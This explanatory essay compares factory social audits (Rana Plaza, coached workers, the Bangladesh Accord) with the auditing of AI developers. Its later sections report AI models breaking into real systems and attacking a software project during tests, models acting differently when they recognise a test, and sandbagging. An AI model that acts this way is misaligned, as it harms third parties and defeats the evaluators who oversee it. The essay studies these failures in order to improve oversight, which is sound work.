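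A few months before the Rana Plaza collapse, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, one of the factories in the building, for a member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of brands and retailers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Germany Paved the Way for Revamping “Social Audits,” Italy Should Follow* (2018), TÜV later said it had followed BSCI's procedures, which did not cover fire and building safety. Bureau Veritas audited another factory in the building in 2011 and 2012 for the Canadian retailer Loblaws. According to a summary of the lawsuit *Das v. George Weston*, Loblaws chose a "basic social audit" both times, which did not assess the building's structure or its compliance with building codes. *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, 2017), from the law firm that represented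 Bureau Veritas, also calls them "limited social audits".

The Gujarat reforms would not have helped here, because nobody had asked whether the building was structurally sound. A second auditor using the same checklist would have missed the same danger. Finding it would have taken a structural engineer, while interviewing workers about unpaid overtime usually takes different skills.

ECCHR's *More for show than safety* points out that the TÜV auditor's report called the building's construction quality good. This was worse than leaving the subject out, because readers couldn't tell that nobody had examined the structure. The report could accurately have said "not assessed" instead.

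Some of the alleged failures at Phantom were within the auditor's remit. ECCHR and its partners say TÜV also missed child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women. The complaint they brought in Germany ended in 2018 without a settlement, although the German authorities expressed concern about auditors' expertise, their methods and the way they are paid.

### How a factory prepares for an audit

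A social audit normally takes half a day to a few days. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, most with more than ten years' experience, and 23 people from suppliers and brands. One auditor asked why a supplier would hire a firm that takes three days when a rival will do the job in half a day for less money. The same auditor had worked on an investigation of an Asian manufacturer. It took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands usually pay for such investigations only after a scandal or the threat of an import ban.

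Short visits are more of a problem because auditors often don't see the factory on an ordinary day. Factories usually know the date or at least the period when auditors will come, and some use the time to prepare to mislead them.

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes how they do it. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, interviewed workers from nearly 20 clothing factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. It spoke to them away from work and without their employers' knowledge. They described several methods:

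- Managers and recruiters told workers what to say about their age, their hours or the fees they had paid to get the job.
- They falsified dates of birth, medical records and receipts.
- They hid adolescents on the premises during audits or told them to stay away. Workers reported this at almost all the sites in India and Myanmar.

Transparentem also cites reports that factories have walled off areas, invented whole teams of workers on paper and taken auditors to a better factory than the one they meant to inspect. In India and China, some consultants specialise in helping factories deceive auditors.

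Workers may help deceive auditors because an honest answer could put their jobs at risk. Some told Transparentem they feared that buyers would cancel orders if the auditor found violations. An auditor who interviews 20 workers on the factory floor may therefore hear the same reassuring story 20 times, which is hardly better evidence than hearing it once from the manager.

It is hard to say how common this deception is. Transparentem found evidence of it at most of the sites in its published investigations, but it didn't choose the sites at random, and its investigators didn't ask everyone a standard set of questions about audits. The subject often came up by chance. Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Myanmar and Malaysia denied the findings.

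Transparentem also cites larger studies that suggest a serious problem. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor at Cornell University, examined more than 40,000 audits in 12 countries and found that 45% relied on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40% described meeting workers who seemed to have been coached. The Fair Labor Association reported in 2010 that 40% of the suppliers it audited that year had presented fake wage records. These figures measure different things, and "unreliable" needn't mean fraudulent, but they also leave out the most successful deceptions, which nobody noticed.

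Auditors sometimes find a problem and leave it out of the report. Several told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones by email or word of mouth instead. Several also said the pressure was worse when the supplier paid for the audit, which fits what Short, Toffel and Hugill found in their data.

### Harassment that audits hardly ever record

Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 study of 21,041 social audit reports from 2011 to 2017, in which auditors recorded few problems with child labour, forced labour, discrimination, harassment or freedom of association. The study suggests that visits of a few days may be too short to uncover these abuses. But the abuses might also have been rare in the factories visited, so a low count alone can't show that auditors missed them. Showing that would require measuring the same abuses in another way.

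According to Human Rights Watch, 30% of workers in Bangladesh who took anonymous-style surveys by the auditing firm ELEVATE said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. ELEVATE's social audits in the same period reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment, in 0.18% of cases. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported experiencing sexual harassment, while 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment.

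One of these percentages counts workers and the other counts audit results, a difference that, if anything, makes the audits look worse. Suppose 30% of the workers in a factory have seen or experienced harassment, and an auditor interviews ten of them at random. The chance that none of the ten has anything to report is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Harassment may be concentrated in certain factories, which would make it easier to miss in the others, but bad luck in choosing interviewees can't explain a gap this large. The auditors must have interviewed many workers who knew about harassment and didn't mention it, or they never asked.

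ELEVATE drew a similar conclusion in 2019, saying that social audits "are not designed to capture" sensitive abuses such as forced labour and harassment. A brand could still commission an audit, receive a report that listed no harassment, and tell its customers that there was none.

### Recent findings and the industry's reply

More audits don't necessarily solve the problem. FEMNET's *The Audit Charade* describes a 2026 study by the Bangladesh Institute for Labour Studies, which interviewed 384 workers from 25 factories in Savar, an industrial area near Dhaka. The factories received eight or nine audits a month. Owners said each audit cost $2,000 to $8,000, which they mostly paid themselves. If those figures are right, a factory was spending at least $190,000 a year on audits.

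Yet 89% of the workers said they regularly worked more than ten hours a day. They described being told to say only good things, and the study reports that factories kept two or even three sets of books. One interviewee knew of a factory whose compliance report showed no overtime after 5 p.m., although work there rarely ended before 10. The managers would close the doors and windows and keep work going with the lights on. Unannounced visits didn't always help, because factories heard about them in advance.

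FEMNET, a German women's rights organisation, cautions that the study has no comparison group of uncertified factories, so it can't show whether certification made conditions better or worse. Workers reported some improvements, such as better ventilation and less child labour, but these may have come from government action or from the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement that followed Rana Plaza.

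The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) checked the list and found that several factories did not hold the certificates they claimed, because they had never been certified or had lost their certification. Its audits had confirmed several of the problems at the others. So some auditors were finding violations, but the workers rarely saw the results. Fair Wear, another scheme in the study, replied that it does not certify factories and had not assessed any of the 25.

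Brands often leave these complications out when they talk to shoppers. *Audited ≠ Ethical*, by the Dutch research group SOMO and two partner organisations, examined claims by dozens of clothing brands. In it, Vogt explains that WE Fashion reported in 2024 that its factories were 100% compliant with its goal of no forced labour, although Transparentem had found evidence of forced labour at one of its suppliers in Mauritius the year before. WE Fashion said it did not rely solely on audits, conceded that its claims "could have been clearer" and ended its relationship with the supplier in July 2025. The Dutch consumer regulator has agreed to look into how it can stop brands from using audits and certificates misleadingly.

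The auditing industry responds that nobody should treat an audit as a guarantee. Amfori (2025), the association that runs BSCI, says BSCI is not a certification system. It says an audit provides a "snapshot" of conditions and that audits are "not a standalone solution" for companies checking their suppliers.

Amfori is right about the limits of a visit, and a brand that advertises more than its auditor found is responsible for its own claims. But calling an audit a snapshot doesn't account for deception. A snapshot is accurate about the moment it was taken, while an audit of a factory that has hidden its youngest workers is wrong even about the day of the visit. If audits can't be relied on to find forced labour, harassment or a building about to collapse, brands also need another way to find them, and Amfori's reply doesn't offer one.

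### What the Bangladesh Accord did differently

After Rana Plaza, European clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The global union federations UNI and IndustriALL have signed its current version, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, with more than 240 brands. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, has carried out the inspections since 2020.

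Brands that sign the agreement list their factories, and engineers inspect each one for fire, electrical, structural and boiler hazards. Every fault goes into a corrective action plan with a deadline, and inspectors return to check the repairs. Anyone can look up a factory's inspection report, its plan and its progress. A factory that refuses to make repairs loses the business of every brand in the agreement. By about 2016, 31 factories had been disqualified in this way, according to TriplePundit.

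| | Typical social audit | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Report on working conditions | Get specified hazards repaired |
| Who must act | Depends on the client | Brands, under a contract with unions |
| Role of unions | Little or none | Share control with the brands |
| Inspectors | Social auditors | Engineers |
| Results | Usually confidential | Public, for each factory |
| If a factory refuses repairs | One client may leave | All member brands leave |

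Losing all these buyers matters more to a factory than a bad audit report. A factory that fails an ordinary audit can hide the problem from its other customers or hire a more lenient auditor. Under the Accord it can't easily do either, because the faults are public and the brands have agreed to act together. The unions also have a contract they can enforce against a brand that would rather keep buying cheap shirts from a dangerous factory.

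Hospitals could copy much of this. A few hundred could agree to publish a list of faults and stop buying any record-summarising model whose developer misses the deadline for fixing one. This would give them more influence than a certificate does. They would need enough market share to make the threat credible, and competition law might limit what they could agree to.

### What the Accord's figures mean

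As of 30 September 2026, International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reports 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers. Inspectors have made 76,804 inspections and recorded 297,126 safety findings, and the average repair rate is 81%.

That comes to about 168 findings and 43 inspections for every factory now in the programme. The true averages are probably lower, because the totals go back years and likely include factories that have since left. Even so, this is a different kind of scrutiny from a two-day visit with a checklist. The findings also reflect poorly on the earlier social audits, since many of these buildings had been through the same brands' compliance programmes before anyone sent an engineer.

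An average of 81% still leaves many repairs undone and gives little information about which ones. Suppose a factory fixes 90 of its 100 faults but still has no working sprinklers. Its repair rate is 90%, but its workers could still die in a fire. The Accord's steering committee has recognised this problem. According to International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, the committee revised how it calculates repair rates, and since January 2026 quarterly reports have given separate figures for the repairs most likely to save lives. The change is sensible, but it means the new percentage is not directly comparable with the older ones.

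Some factories also miss their deadlines. The public list labels a number of them "behind schedule", including some that are due to close, and shows no progress at one factory with 2,500 workers. These delays look bad for the Accord, but buyers can see them. The SA8000 certificate at Ali Enterprises gave buyers no comparable list of what still needed fixing.

The Accord's standard has also had gaps. At first it didn't cover boilers. After a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, the Accord began a trial of boiler inspections, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. Boilers are now a normal part of the programme. The Nation's *This Is How You Make Garment Factories Safer* pointed out that the original agreement also didn't deal directly with chemicals, machinery accidents or repetitive strain.

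### Who paid for the repairs

NYU's Stern School of Business (2017) noted that neither the Accord nor a similar American scheme firmly obliged brands to pay for repairs such as fire doors and stronger columns. A factory that couldn't afford them might lose its customers. Managers interviewed for a study described on an LSE blog complained that they had received no loans or other assistance.

Some factories did get financial help. One testimonial on the International Accord's website describes a grant for 75% of the cost of a fire detection and protection system, with an interest-free loan from a buyer for the rest. But the organisation chose that testimonial for its own website, so it is poor evidence of what usually happened.

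The cost may have driven some factories out of business. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28% fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would otherwise have had. The estimate depends on how well a weighted mix of other cases, known as a synthetic control, represents Bangladesh without the disaster, which is difficult to check. If it is roughly right, part of any improvement in safety came from closing factories rather than repairing them. Those job losses would improve the safety statistics even if the workers moved to more dangerous work.

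### Complaint channels

The Accord lets workers report safety problems between inspections through a complaints mechanism. This addresses a weakness that better auditor training cannot remove, because auditors are at a factory for only a few days a year, while workers are there year-round.

Suppose a manager locks a fire exit on 60 of the factory's 300 working days. An inspector who arrives unannounced on a random day has a 20% chance of finding it locked, and one who gives notice has almost no chance. The person who works next to the door could notice on any of those 60 days, and needs only a safe way to tell someone who can act.

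Making it safe to report problems is the difficult part. A phone number is of little use to a worker who expects to be sacked for calling it, and most workers in FEMNET's wider surveys said they were not allowed to form a union. Clinicians who use an AI model are in a similar position to the worker by the door. They may notice a missing allergy that no test covered, but a developer or certifier will learn of it only if reporting is easy and someone is required to respond.

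### Boudreau's trial of safety committees

The best experimental evidence on giving workers a formal role in safety comes from a separate scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Several American retailers refused to join the Accord because it included unions and binding arbitration, so they formed the Alliance, which eventually had 29 member companies and covered 600 to 700 factories. Dollars & Sense's *After Horror, Change?* criticised the Alliance for having no labour representatives and not being legally binding. But a factory that failed to comply lost all the Alliance's buyers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories before it closed at the end of 2018.

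Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but many committees existed mainly on paper. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau tested what happened when the Alliance enforced the requirement. She randomly divided 84 factories, with nearly 92,000 workers in total, into 41 that entered the Alliance's programme immediately and 43 that entered after the study.

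In the first group, four members of each committee received two days of training. The committee wrote an action plan, and for six months the Alliance used emails, phone calls and visits to check whether the committee was carrying it out. Repeated failure to send evidence could lead to suspension. Boudreau's own team visited all the factories at the start, after about five months and after nine or ten months. The factories didn't know which group they were in.

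Safety improved a little. By the second visit, factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on compliance with the committee law and about 0.16 higher on a combined measure of safety and awareness. Workers were 9% to 18% more likely to be wearing the right protective equipment or using machines with proper guards. They also made about 15% fewer visits to factory clinics, which would mean roughly 11 visits a day instead of 13 in a factory of 1,200 people. Boudreau treats the clinic result as suggestive, because records were available for only 62 factories.

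Officially recorded injuries, meanwhile, rose by about 25%, although the increase was not statistically significant. Minor injuries accounted for the rise, probably because workers became more willing to report injuries and committees became better at recording them. A regulator that judged factories only by their injury registers could have concluded that the programme had made them more dangerous. Developers who encourage users to report AI errors may face the same problem.

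Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in factories that already held regular meetings between managers and workers, which Boudreau uses as a sign of good management, and by only 0.08 in the others. Safety also seemed to improve more in the better-managed factories, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the gain in compliance remained, but the gain in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Boudreau found no sign that the programme reduced wages, employment or productivity.

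The trial also served as a back-check on the Alliance. Of 36 committees that had entered the programme by the second visit, 13 had not carried out a risk assessment, one of their main legal duties. The Alliance's records showed that all 13 had done so. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had passed every committee that should have failed on this item, so f was 100%. The Alliance could cut a factory off from 29 buyers and was monitoring these factories intensively, but much of its evidence came from the factories themselves.

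Boudreau's trial does not measure the effect of the Accord or of repairing buildings. Every factory in the trial was already subject to the Alliance's building inspections, and the committees made no detectable difference to the pace of those repairs. The trial also cannot show an effect on deaths, because nobody died at work in any of the factories during the study, and severe injuries were too rare to study properly. Some factories in the comparison group may have prepared early for a programme they knew was coming. If so, the real effects were somewhat larger than the estimates.

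### Whether the Accord saved lives

The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* claims that the Accord prevented hundreds, and probably thousands, of deaths. That is plausible, because inspectors found an enormous number of hazards, factories have repaired most of them, and workers are safer in buildings with working alarms and exits. But the estimate isn't based on a comparison with what would have happened without the Accord.

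Comparing deaths before and after would not show whether the binding repairs made factories safer. In the year before Rana Plaza, labour organisations identified at least 128 deaths in Bangladesh's clothing industry, according to Boudreau. The collapse killed almost nine times as many people, so any comparison that includes 2013 will make almost any later policy look successful. The industry has not had another disaster on that scale, but if the chance of one were 5% each year, there would be a 51% chance of going 13 years without one even if nothing had changed.

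Broader studies give some evidence that the Accord helped, but they don't isolate its effect. VoxEU's *The effect of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* reports that garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations after Rana Plaza, relative to what researchers would have expected from other industries. The measure includes benefits as well as health and safety, and the change reflects the combined effect of the Accord, the Alliance and government action at the time. In the survey on the LSE blog, workers at factories in the Accord or the Alliance reported better health and safety than workers elsewhere. But those factories supplied big Western brands and may have had better conditions to begin with.

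There is good evidence that the Accord got dangerous buildings repaired, and weaker evidence that working conditions improved as a result. Nobody knows how many deaths and injuries it prevented. A randomised trial started in 2013, before most of the repairs, could have measured this, but it would have meant leaving thousands of people in buildings that engineers had good reason to think might burn or collapse.

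## What AI auditors can see and test

What AI auditors can learn depends mainly on which systems, records and people the developer gives them access to. Someone who audits a model over the internet can only send it text and read the reply, unless the developer allows more. A factory inspector can at least push a fire door to see whether it opens, although coached workers limited what factory auditors could learn.

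### Six kinds of access

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of advanced AI had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few developers allowed more. Each kind of access supports some safety claims and leaves others untested:

| What the auditor gets | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The product rarely made serious errors on these records | The company has no riskier model in-house |
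| The model without safeguards | The model failed at this dangerous task even with nothing blocking it | The safeguards work |
| Model internals | The model probably isn't hiding an ability | The company follows its release policy |
| Training records | The model didn't see the test questions during training | The model is safe in a hospital |
| Staff interviews | Staff know the release procedure and say they follow it | Staff would admit to skipping it |
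| Company-wide documents | This release went through the required checks | The files are complete |

The hospital could test the public product itself. If one summary omits the patient's allergies, that proves the model can make this error, but the hospital can only use a run of good summaries to estimate an upper limit on how often it happens with similar records.

Developers add safeguards to their models, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If a product refuses to help with a cyberattack, an auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Testing the model without safeguards shows whether it has the skill and how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

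Testing can be dangerous. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had given them internet access.

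A model's internals include its weights, the numbers that training produces, and its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. An auditor who can study these, or train the model a little further, has a better chance of spotting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Training records can show whether the model was trained on the test questions. They can also help reveal a model the company hasn't disclosed. If an auditor can account for 97% of the computing power a company used, an undisclosed training run can have used at most the other 3%.

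Interviews can uncover differences between written policy and what people do. Kim and colleagues wrote interview questions for everyone from a system's leaders to the people it affects. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They report early evidence that it finds problems specific to each system. But if a manager chooses the interviewees, an engineer may be as careful about what they say as a coached factory worker.

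Company-wide documents help auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, which means judging a company by its best-behaved system. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally, which its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2. An auditor who tested only the public products would have learned nothing about it. A company may also protect its public product well but its model weights badly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

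### What each assurance level takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. It rates confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. A level 3 audit could find, with high assurance, that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Typical work | Very rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Most of what the company says | Weeks of testing one system, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
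| 2, moderate | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | Months of repeating company tests, interviewing staff and reading decision records | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years of access to any system, person or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Constant checks of hardware and records by several independent teams, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

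A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor can't detect deliberate concealment and can say little about the company beyond the system being audited.

A level 2 auditor can catch a company that is careless or reports only its best test results, but success depends heavily on how the sample is chosen. Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped the safety check in two of them. An auditor who examines five decisions at random has a 76% chance of missing both. If the developer picks the five, the auditor will almost certainly miss them.

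Level 3 is meant to catch most concealment, and it requires someone other than the auditee to pay for the audit. Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea for Level 4 from arms control, and suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice because few evaluations had reached even that by the end of 2025. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts that developers drew up case by case. They tested what models could do and paid much less attention to how companies managed risk. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, the nonprofit whose funding and free credits came up earlier, among the first level 1 audits. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk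 Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts, including an unredacted one, of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, so one of the deepest outside reviews of the time consisted largely of checking the company's reasoning.

Access has improved since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. Brundage and colleagues had expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. Audits of these four companies may now go beyond level 1, although level 2 also requires months of work and stricter rules on auditors' independence.

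Levels 3 and 4 are much harder because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. Someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and may leave little trace. Auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power and notice important changes as they happen, all without exposing secrets. Some of the tools they would need exist only as research. Brundage and colleagues were unsure about timing, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, only if large investments began soon.

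Low-tech methods could help in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers who report something the auditors haven't seen. They also suggest having auditors work inside the company with the same access as its staff, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do in the United States.

### Tests that miss the danger

Better access doesn't help if the auditor runs the wrong test. Suppose an auditor gives the summarising model 3,000 complete patient records and finds no allergies missing from its summaries. But the hospital runs the model inside software that cuts long records short before they reach it, so some patients' allergies are still left out.

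The auditor is at fault if the standard covers the whole product, but if it covers only the model, the standard itself is flawed. Brundage and colleagues warn in general terms that individually safe parts can be unsafe together.

Tests for dangerous abilities can also miss ones that a model has. An auditor may conclude that a model can't plan a cyberattack only because the auditor gave it poor instructions or too little time. A more determined attacker might get the model to plan one. This error is especially likely in Level 1 audits because the auditor has only a few weeks to find out what the model can do.

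A test can also become too easy. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated, meaning scores had reached the top of the scale. A saturated test can't distinguish a model that can barely do the tasks from one that could do far harder ones. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

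Asking a model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for observing it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model attacked a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. An auditor who only asked questions could have received reassuring answers.

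### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves more carefully than it does in ordinary use, the test makes it look safer than it is, and the model may pass certification when it should fail.

In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were in a test. They may have become safer, behaved better because they recognised the replay, or both. The attack rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

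Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns, among the limitations of its own case, that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Counting how often a model mentions being tested won't show how common this awareness is, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

An auditor needs to know how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a summarising model makes a serious error in 2% of ordinary summaries. It recognises 75% of the auditor's tests and makes no serious errors in those, but keeps its 2% error rate in the rest. The auditor will measure an error rate of 0.5%, so the model would pass a standard that allows 1%. If recognising a test didn't change the model's behaviour, the auditor would measure the true 2%, however many tests the model recognised.

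The average rate can also be low when the rate on the most important tests is high. If a model recognises 50 tests out of 1,000, the average rate is 5%. But if all 50 are among the 100 tests that give it a chance to do something dangerous, the rate on those 100 tests is 50%.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the auditor also gets fewer useful results. Suppose an auditor finds no serious errors in 3,000 summaries, which would normally be enough to support an upper limit of one serious error in 1,000. If the model behaved unusually well in 2,400 of them because it recognised the test, only the other 600 are evidence about ordinary use, and they support a limit of only about one in 200.

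Believing it is in a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may attack more freely in a test than it would elsewhere, which would make the test exaggerate the danger. A model may also wrongly think nothing is at stake when it isn't being tested, which is more worrying.

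A fairly good remedy for the summarising model is for the hospital to let it do its normal work and have clinicians check a random sample of its summaries afterwards, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. If the error rate is much higher than in the audit, the model may have recognised that the audit was a test, or the hospital's records may be harder to summarise. This method can't be used for rare and catastrophic behaviour, because the catastrophe would have to happen before clinicians could detect the problem.

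### Conclusions that lapse

An accurate audit result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The developer may change the model's instructions, tools or filters, or the rules that send some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

Suppose the developer updates the summarising product every week, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking the way it handles allergies. If nobody repairs the fault, the product has a 65% chance of being broken by the end of a one-year certificate. If it does break, the certificate that was correct when the auditor signed it becomes a false pass, because the product no longer meets the standard.

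Safeguards can also have faults that the developer doesn't notice. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed a gap in a classifier that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and then retroactively worsened its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safeguards and the way customers use it. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would be flagged or downgraded automatically until an auditor has reviewed it. They also want auditors to check different things at different speeds:

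- Slow-changing parts of a company, such as its culture and decision-making, would get a thorough assessment once or twice a year.
- A new model or a serious incident would trigger a review of its own.
- Automated monitoring would watch the product's behaviour all the time.

METR already ties its conclusions to versions and dates. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A separate *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revision METR received on 3 March. METR said it would publish another review if changes in the final public version affected its opinion. Its study of four companies also gives the exact period it assessed, 16 February to 16 March.

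Deciding which changes are material is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. If every small change suspends a certificate, buyers will learn to ignore suspensions, and a developer might delay a useful repair to avoid one. If only a new model counts, a software change that cuts records short would never trigger a review.

At $20 a summary, repeating a 3,000-summary test after every weekly update would cost more than $3 million a year, while checking 150 summaries each week would cost $156,000. Certifiers might sensibly use the small test for ordinary updates and the full one for new models, and treat any fall in the small test's results as a reason to suspend the certificate. The small test would catch a fault that affects many patients but could easily miss a rare one.

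### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models as they stood on 15 July. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, which here means the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend and does great harm. The report rated this risk as low, up from very low in the previous report.

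Anthropic's case consists of linked claims, made with different degrees of confidence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe.

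Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contains material that the public version leaves out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR says Anthropic's feedback led to minor edits but didn't change any conclusion.

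Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

The reason a model is judged safe affects how long that judgment will last. If the model is safe because it can't do much harm, that gives no reassurance about a more capable successor, while good safeguards give a little if they also work on the successor. METR's 2025 review also agreed that the risk was low partly because the models' abilities were limited, so this part of the case has been getting weaker as the models improve.

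Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This is a serious reservation because a test that would produce the same result at either level of risk provides no evidence about which level is correct.

A reassuring report is weaker evidence of low risk when a riskier developer could often produce one too. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that a developer's models are low-risk. A low-risk developer would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time, and a riskier one would do so 60% of the time. By the formula used earlier for certificates, a reassuring report should make the reader 93% sure. If the riskier developer could produce one only 10% of the time, the reader should be almost 99% sure.

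In METR's review, examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving them out, but someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers of METR's review learned that the examples had lowered the reviewers' confidence in the monitoring, although they still couldn't see the examples themselves.

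METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude models automating research. METR's next review of the subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and used far more non-public data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

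### How much a pass would have kept

If Anthropic had sought certification under a standard that required the catastrophic risk from misalignment to be low, it would have passed, based on the best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues. It would have failed if the standard had required enough evidence to rule out misalignment confidently. Because the same review could have led to either result, readers would have learned more about the standard than about the models from a pass or fail alone.

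A pass also wouldn't have shown that the conclusion rested on the models' limited abilities, that the monitoring looked weaker from the inside, or that the reviewers had done no tests of their own. It might not have made the date clear either. The review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covers, and Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

In defence of certificates, a hospital's purchasing manager is not going to read 186 pages and then a review of them. Most buyers need something short. But the important qualifications would fit in two sentences:

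*The risk from models in use on 15 July 2026 is probably low, mainly because of their limited abilities. This is a limited review of the company's own evidence, and it can't rule out misalignment.*

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, a standard public summary that gives the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could write the summary if the auditor confirms that it is fair. Such a summary would have been useful for Anthropic's report, because a fair one would have had to reflect the withheld examples.

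Shorter statements still lose information, and a hurried manager may read only "probably low". Printing a sentence on the certificate at least gives the manager a chance to read it.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be nervous about giving auditors deeper access. Model weights are valuable and easy to copy, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor who works for several rivals could also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

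An audit team may add little to the number of people who could leak something. If 1,000 employees can already see a set of documents, ten auditors increase that number by 1%. But a well-run company gives very few people access to the model's weights, so ten more could be a large increase.

Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. Auditors can work at the company's offices on its own monitored computers. The company can also split the most sensitive material among auditors so that no one sees all of it. When one firm considers buying another, it may use a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information could give an unfair advantage.

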